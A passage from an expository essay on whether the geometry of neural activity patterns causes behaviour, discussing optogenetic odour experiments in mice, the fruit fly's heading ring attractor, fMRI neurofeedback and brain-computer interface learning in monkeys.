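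Parallel directions can't be the whole explanation either. When Zeng and Wang trained the higher layers, the average cosine between directions there rose to about 0.87, but accuracy improved less than with ordinary training. A model also has to detect that the rule has changed and connect the new rule to the right response, and its geometry can be very regular even if it does neither.

It is also hard to change only the geometry by training. The training has to use the rule that applied on each trial to calculate the steps between contexts, so it may also have taught the models to keep better track of the rule, which alone could have improved their answers. To separate the two effects, we could train two groups of models in which the rule is equally easy to decode, one with parallel steps and the other with steps that point in different directions for different words. If only the first group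 learned to switch all its answers after one mistake, the arrangement of the patterns would be responsible, since both groups would have the same information.

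## Interventions in brains

An experimenter can set every unit in an artificial network to any value and then run the same input again. In a brain, researchers can only stimulate some of the neurons, or reward an animal or a person for producing a certain pattern of neural activity. Most such experiments change one pattern and measure what the animal does. A few change the distance between two patterns, and one well-known experiment changes how the patterns are read out while leaving the patterns themselves unchanged.

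### An artificial smell

In a mouse's nose, neurons with the same type of odour receptor send their fibres to the same small clusters, called glomeruli, in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smell. An odour activates some of these glomeruli in a certain order. Chong, Moroni and colleagues (2020) replaced the odour with light in *Manipulating synthetic optogenetic odors reveals the coding logic of olfactory perception*. They used optogenetics, in which a genetic change makes the glomeruli respond to light, and lit six spots on the bulb one after another. Each spot covered one to three glomeruli, according to Fisher Scientific's *Rodent Reactions to Fake Smells Offer Clues About Brain Function*. The mice learned to report the pattern by licking one of two spouts.

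Once a mouse knew its pattern, the researchers replaced some of the spots, changed when they lit up, or did both. Recognition got worse as the pattern departed further from the one the mouse had learned. A simple model predicted how much worse. In outline, it adds up the changes,

mismatch = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆,

where c₁ is how much the first spot in the sequence has changed, c₂ how much the second has changed, and so on. The weights w are larger for earlier spots. Changing the first glomeruli reduced accuracy by as much as 30 percent and changing the last by as little as 5 percent, according to Technology Networks' *Synthetic smells help reveal how the brain perceives odor*.

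An ordinary RDM would not show this difference. If we write each pattern as a list with a 1 for every lit spot and a 0 for every other possible spot, replacing any one spot moves the pattern by a distance of √2, whether that spot came first or last.

Timing shows an even clearer mismatch between Euclidean distance and the functional distance that predicts behaviour. Chong and colleagues found that the mice relied on when the spots lit up relative to one another, and hardly at all on when they lit up relative to the mouse's sniff. Suppose we list the six times in milliseconds from the start of the sniff. Delaying the whole sequence by 30 milliseconds moves the list by √(6 × 30²), or about 73, and should make little difference to the mouse. Delaying only the first spot by 30 milliseconds moves the list by 30, but should make recognition worse.

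This experiment also helps separate the generalising reader from the look-up reader, which requires showing that the response to one pattern depends on where another pattern lies. Each mouse spent weeks learning its own randomly chosen pattern (Chong, 2020, *Synthetic odors created by activating brain cells help neuroscientists understand how smell*), so the same light sequence could be close to one mouse's learned pattern and far from another's. Since recognition depended on how much the sequence differed from the learned pattern, meanings that glomeruli have fixed from birth can't explain it.

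The mouse could recognise the pattern without its brain storing a copy and measuring the distance to it. In the model, each spot contributes separately to the total, as in a weighted sum. Training might have strengthened the connections from the right spots at the right times, so that recognition would fade as the pattern changed. Either way, what the mouse learned about one pattern determines how it responds to others nearby, as with the generalising reader.

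Some side effects are easy to exclude. Only mice with the light-sensitive protein could detect the spots, so the mice weren't just seeing the light. Patterns with a changed first spot and patterns with a changed last spot are equally new, so novelty can't explain a difference in how mice respond to them, though it may put a mouse off both. *Illuminating odors* describes an earlier experiment by Smear and co-workers in which mice were very good at detecting the stimulation of a single glomerulus, so one spot isn't necessarily too weak to notice, although it may be harder to notice at the end of a sequence.

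The light acted on the input to the olfactory bulb, so everything downstream received the altered pattern. The experiment shows that behaviour depends on differences at this early stage, but not where in the brain those differences have their effect. It also provides little evidence about success relevance. The artificial odours had no chemistry, and the experimenters decided which pattern earned water, so the odours had no natural similarity for the neural distances to match.

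### The fly's compass

A fruit fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons near the centre of its brain. At any moment, a group of neighbouring neurons on the ring is active, and this "bump" of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Neighbouring positions stand for neighbouring headings. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, moved the bump with a laser to find out how the circuit works.

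They fixed each fly's head in place and let it fly in front of a display that turned when the fly tried to turn. They then aimed a laser at one of eight places on the ring for about a second. A new bump appeared there and the old one faded. After the laser was off, in darkness, the new bump settled at the usual size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to nearby positions. This part of the study used 13 flies, and the laser had no such effect in flies without the light-sensitive protein.

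The gradual drift is informative because a circuit could also maintain a single bump by letting all the neurons compete equally. In that case, random fluctuations would sometimes send the bump to a distant place in one step. Kim and colleagues compared circuits of the form

τ df_n/dt = −f_n + φ(Σ_m K_m f_{n−m}).

Here f_n is the activity of neuron n, τ sets how quickly it changes, and φ turns the neuron's total input into activity. K_m is the effective strength of the connection between neurons m places apart. In the model that best fitted the data, neurons excite their close neighbours (K is positive) and inhibit all other neurons equally (K has the same negative value).

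A made-up example shows why adjacency then matters. Suppose the ring has 16 neurons, and neurons 7 to 10 are equally active. Each active neuron adds 1 to its own input and to the inputs of its immediate neighbours, and subtracts 0.5 from the others. Neuron 11, just beyond the bump, receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while neurons further away receive −2. A small random push can therefore activate neuron 11 and shift the bump by one place, but activating a neuron further away takes a much larger push. If every neuron inhibited every other neuron equally, neuron 11 would be no easier to activate than the other inactive neurons.

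In this example, a neuron a quarter of the way round the ring is also no easier to activate than one on the opposite side. Kim and colleagues tested this by lighting two narrow areas in succession, either 90 or 180 degrees apart. The laser power needed to make the bump jump did not differ significantly between the two distances (p = 0.10). The main rival model, in which connection strength changes smoothly with distance around the whole ring, predicted that longer jumps would need more power.

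The distances between the patterns follow the same rule. With a bump of four equally active neurons out of 16, they are:

| Difference in heading | Neurons that differ | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 2 | 1.41 |
| 45° | 4 | 2.00 |
| 67.5° | 6 | 2.45 |
| 90° | 8 | 2.83 |
| 180° | 8 | 2.83 |

One could therefore correctly infer from an RDM which changes happen easily, but the connections between neurons, not the distances, cause the bump to drift to a neighbouring place. The connections also give the bump its width, so the patterns for neighbouring headings overlap and are close together. If someone rewired the ring so that neurons 1 and 9 became neighbours, the stable patterns, the distances between them and the path of the drift would all change together. The wiring explains both the geometry and the behaviour of the circuit, as the links between place cells do in the route-planning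 example.

Moving the bump also affects what the fly does. In another test, Kim and colleagues left on the display a vertical bar, which flies tend to keep steady in view. The flies turned more in the 47 trials in which the laser moved the bump than in 98 control trials, and their turns varied more after larger shifts of the bump.

*Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* tests the direction of these turns. The researchers made the bump jump by briefly stimulating a second group of neurons. They did this when the bump had been stable, which suggests the fly was trying to walk straight. The fly usually turned soon afterwards in the direction that moved the bump back towards its original position, and in 40 percent of trials the bump returned there. The fly was correcting a heading error that didn't exist, much as the robot arm did when researchers changed its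 estimate of its wrist angle.

The fly turned one way when the bump jumped clockwise and the other way when it jumped anticlockwise. This is good evidence that the fly compares its current heading with a goal that it keeps in memory. Stimulating these neurons might affect steering in some other way, or just startle the fly, but a startled fly would have no reason to turn in a direction that depended on the jump.

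Yet Euclidean distance alone couldn't guide this behaviour. In the table, headings 45 degrees to the left and right of the goal are both 2.00 away from it, but the fly has to turn right from the first and left from the second. The correct turn depends on which side of the goal the bump is on, and an RDM that compared only these two headings with the goal would not show that.

### Reshaping categories with brain-scan feedback

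Researchers can't usually stimulate chosen neurons in healthy people, but they can reward people for producing certain patterns of brain activity. Iordan and co-workers did this in *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain* (2024). Participants lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at abstract shapes. ScienceBlog reports that each shape wobbled until the person's brain activity matched a pattern the researchers had chosen. Participants practised in six daily sessions and earned money when they succeeded. Nobody told them that the researchers had divided the shapes into categories.

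The shapes had to be unfamiliar because people already have ways of grouping most real objects. *Using Closed-Loop Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback to Induce Neural Plasticity and Influence Perception* (Iordan, Ritvo and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier stage of the project, in which the researchers built shapes from seven adjustable dimensions and found that people had no existing tendency to sort them into categories. After the training, participants' behaviour and brain activity were biased towards the new categories, but not towards control categories.

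This method could change the distances between patterns without changing the stimuli. Suppose that four shapes produce activity of 1, 2, 3 and 4 along one direction in visual cortex, and that the researchers want a boundary between the second and the third. Feedback might shift activity for the first two shapes to 1.5 and for the last two to 3.5. This would increase the distance between the second and third shapes from 1 to 2 and reduce the distance between the first and second from 1 to 0. If later processing depends on these distances, people should then find the second and third shapes easier to tell apart, and the first and second harder.

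If this happened, we would expect a bias towards the trained categories, and practice at looking at shapes would not explain why the control categories showed no such bias. However, the researchers rewarded a result without controlling how participants achieved it. A participant might have found that the wobbling stopped sooner when they attended to a certain part of the outline. Attending to that part could change activity in visual cortex and also teach the person to group shapes by it. The neural distances would then have changed alongside perception without causing the change in perception.

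The participants' lack of awareness makes a deliberate strategy less likely, but people can learn what to attend to without being able to describe it. The John Templeton Foundation's *Sculpting minds from the neurons up* notes that participants still had to do mental work, even if its purpose wasn't obvious to them. Researchers could test this explanation by showing a second group the same displays regardless of their own brain activity. If that group also learned the categories, the displays would be responsible rather than the match between brain activity and the chosen pattern.

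Even if the neural change did cause the change in perception, we wouldn't know exactly which change in the neurons was responsible, because very different changes among the neurons within a voxel could have led to the same reward.

An earlier study by Shibata and co-workers, summarised in *Real-Time fMRI in Neuroscience Research and Its Use in Studying the Aging*, used a simpler target. Participants received feedback when activity in their early visual cortex resembled the response to one of three striped images, whose orientations were 60 degrees apart. They didn't know which image was the target. Afterwards they perceived its orientation better than the other two. This suggests that repeatedly producing an activity pattern can improve perception of what it normally represents, but the researchers trained only one pattern and didn't try to change its distance from the others. The pattern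 may simply have become stronger or less noisy.

### Changing the reader instead of the pattern

In a brain–computer interface experiment, the experimenter knows how the system that reads the neural activity works, because they built it. *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) used such an interface to test which activity patterns two monkeys could learn to produce. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets using the activity of 85 to 91 recorded units in motor cortex, each unit being the signal from one electrode.

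At the start of each day, the researchers found the ten dimensions that best captured how the units rose and fell together. They called this the intrinsic manifold, and it amounts to the usual range of the monkey's activity patterns. Leaving aside some smoothing over time, the cursor's velocity was

v = BAh,

where h is the activity pattern, A reduces it to ten numbers, and B turns those ten numbers into horizontal and vertical velocity. The researchers first chose A and B so that the monkey could steer easily. Then they changed one of them. Changing B meant that the monkey could still succeed with its usual patterns, but had to use them for different movements. Changing A meant that it had to produce combinations of activity outside its usual range.

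An example with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose their activity always rises and falls together, so the monkey produces only the patterns (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If the cursor's speed is the sum of the two neurons' activity, these patterns give speeds of 2, 4 and 6. If the researchers change the speed to 8 minus the sum, the same patterns give 6, 4 and 2, and the monkey only has to learn when to use each. If they instead change it to the first neuron's activity minus the second's, all three patterns give 0, and the monkey has to learn to produce a new pattern, such as (2, 1), to move the cursor.

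In the experiment, the monkeys usually regained much of their skill within a session when the new reader used patterns in the usual range, but learned little when it required patterns outside that range. One monkey did 28 sessions of the first kind and 39 of the second, and the other did 14 and 15. The difference was statistically significant in both monkeys (p < 0.001). After practising with patterns in the usual range, the monkeys briefly did worse when the original reader returned, which suggests they had learned something they now had to undo. There was no such after-effect when they had practised with patterns outside the range.

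The second kind of reader might have been harder in some other way, so Sadtler and colleagues made sure that both kinds reduced performance equally at first and required similar changes in the movement directions that individual units preferred. Both kinds were also equally far from the original reader, as measured by the angle between the directions that each reader used. The monkeys hardly moved their hands in either case, so arm movements can't explain the difference.

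The experiment changes the reader without manipulating the distances between patterns. Immediately after the change, the cursor goes the wrong way even though the monkey's patterns and their RDM are unchanged. This is the reverse of the rotated-code problem, in which the code changes and the reader stays the same.

It does show that distance in the space of all possible activity is a poor guide to which patterns a brain can easily produce. In the example with two neurons, (2, 1) is 1 away from (1, 1) and (2, 2) is 1.41 away, but the monkey already produces (2, 2) and would have to learn to produce (2, 1).

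Sadtler and colleagues think the limit probably comes from the connections between the neurons. *Learning constrains further learning, neuroscientists find* (2019) describes support for this from Wärnberg and Kumar's simulated networks, in which patterns within the usual range were easy to rearrange. The experiments may also make the range look narrower than it is. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that most experimental tasks are simple, so they may call for only a few kinds of activity. Simple tasks alone wouldn't explain why the monkeys failed to leave the range when leaving it would have earned rewards, but they had only hours to learn. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that the monkeys might succeed with several days of practice on the same reader.

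When an experiment rewards people or animals for reshaping their own neural geometry, some of the arrangements the experimenter wants to test may be very hard for them to produce. Direct stimulation can force neurons out of their usual range, but later areas then receive unfamiliar patterns, and a change in behaviour may be due more to that unfamiliarity than to the change in distance.

### Why the brain evidence is thinner

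Much of the difficulty comes from the number of neurons. Suppose an area has 10,000 neurons, the difference between two activity patterns is spread evenly over all of them, and an experimenter can control 100. Making those 100 neurons respond identically to both stimuli removes 1 percent of the squared distance, which shortens the distance by about 0.5 percent. In an artificial network, an experimenter could make the two patterns identical.

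Controlling a few neurons can have a large effect on behaviour if they all push downstream activity in the same direction. This is probably why Salzman and co-workers could change a monkey's judgments of motion with an electrode that stimulated neurons preferring the same direction of motion. Pushing activity along one direction that matters is therefore feasible, but rearranging many patterns relative to one another, as Zeng and Wang did by training language models, requires much finer control.

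Brains also react to interventions. When Kim and colleagues created a second bump, the circuit suppressed the first one, so they couldn't add activity in one place without changing the rest of the pattern. This suppression is a useful finding about the fly's single ring, but in a mammal's cortex, where stimulated neurons excite and inhibit thousands of others, experimenters have to record the resulting pattern to know which distance has changed and by how much.

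The readers are usually unknown as well. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful* notes that researchers have measured the connections in the fly's ring but not those between the corresponding neurons in mammals. An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret without knowing the reader, because the area might not contribute to the behaviour, or the experimenter might have moved the patterns in a direction that does not affect the reader.

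More precise stimulation would help with the first of these problems. Chong and colleagues could only light whole spots, but *Olfactory Optogenetics* describes a holographic technique that shapes laser light to activate chosen sets of individual neurons. In principle, an experimenter could use it to test the generalising reader with natural stimuli. The experimenter would train a mouse to avoid one odour, shift the neural pattern for a second odour towards the pattern for the first, and measure whether the mouse avoided the second odour more.

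The comparison would need at least one other shift of the same length that did not move the second pattern closer to the first. If avoidance increased after both shifts, the stimulation might just have disturbed the mouse. The mouse would also have to keep telling the two odours apart in some other task. Otherwise, it might avoid the second odour only because it mistook that odour for the first.
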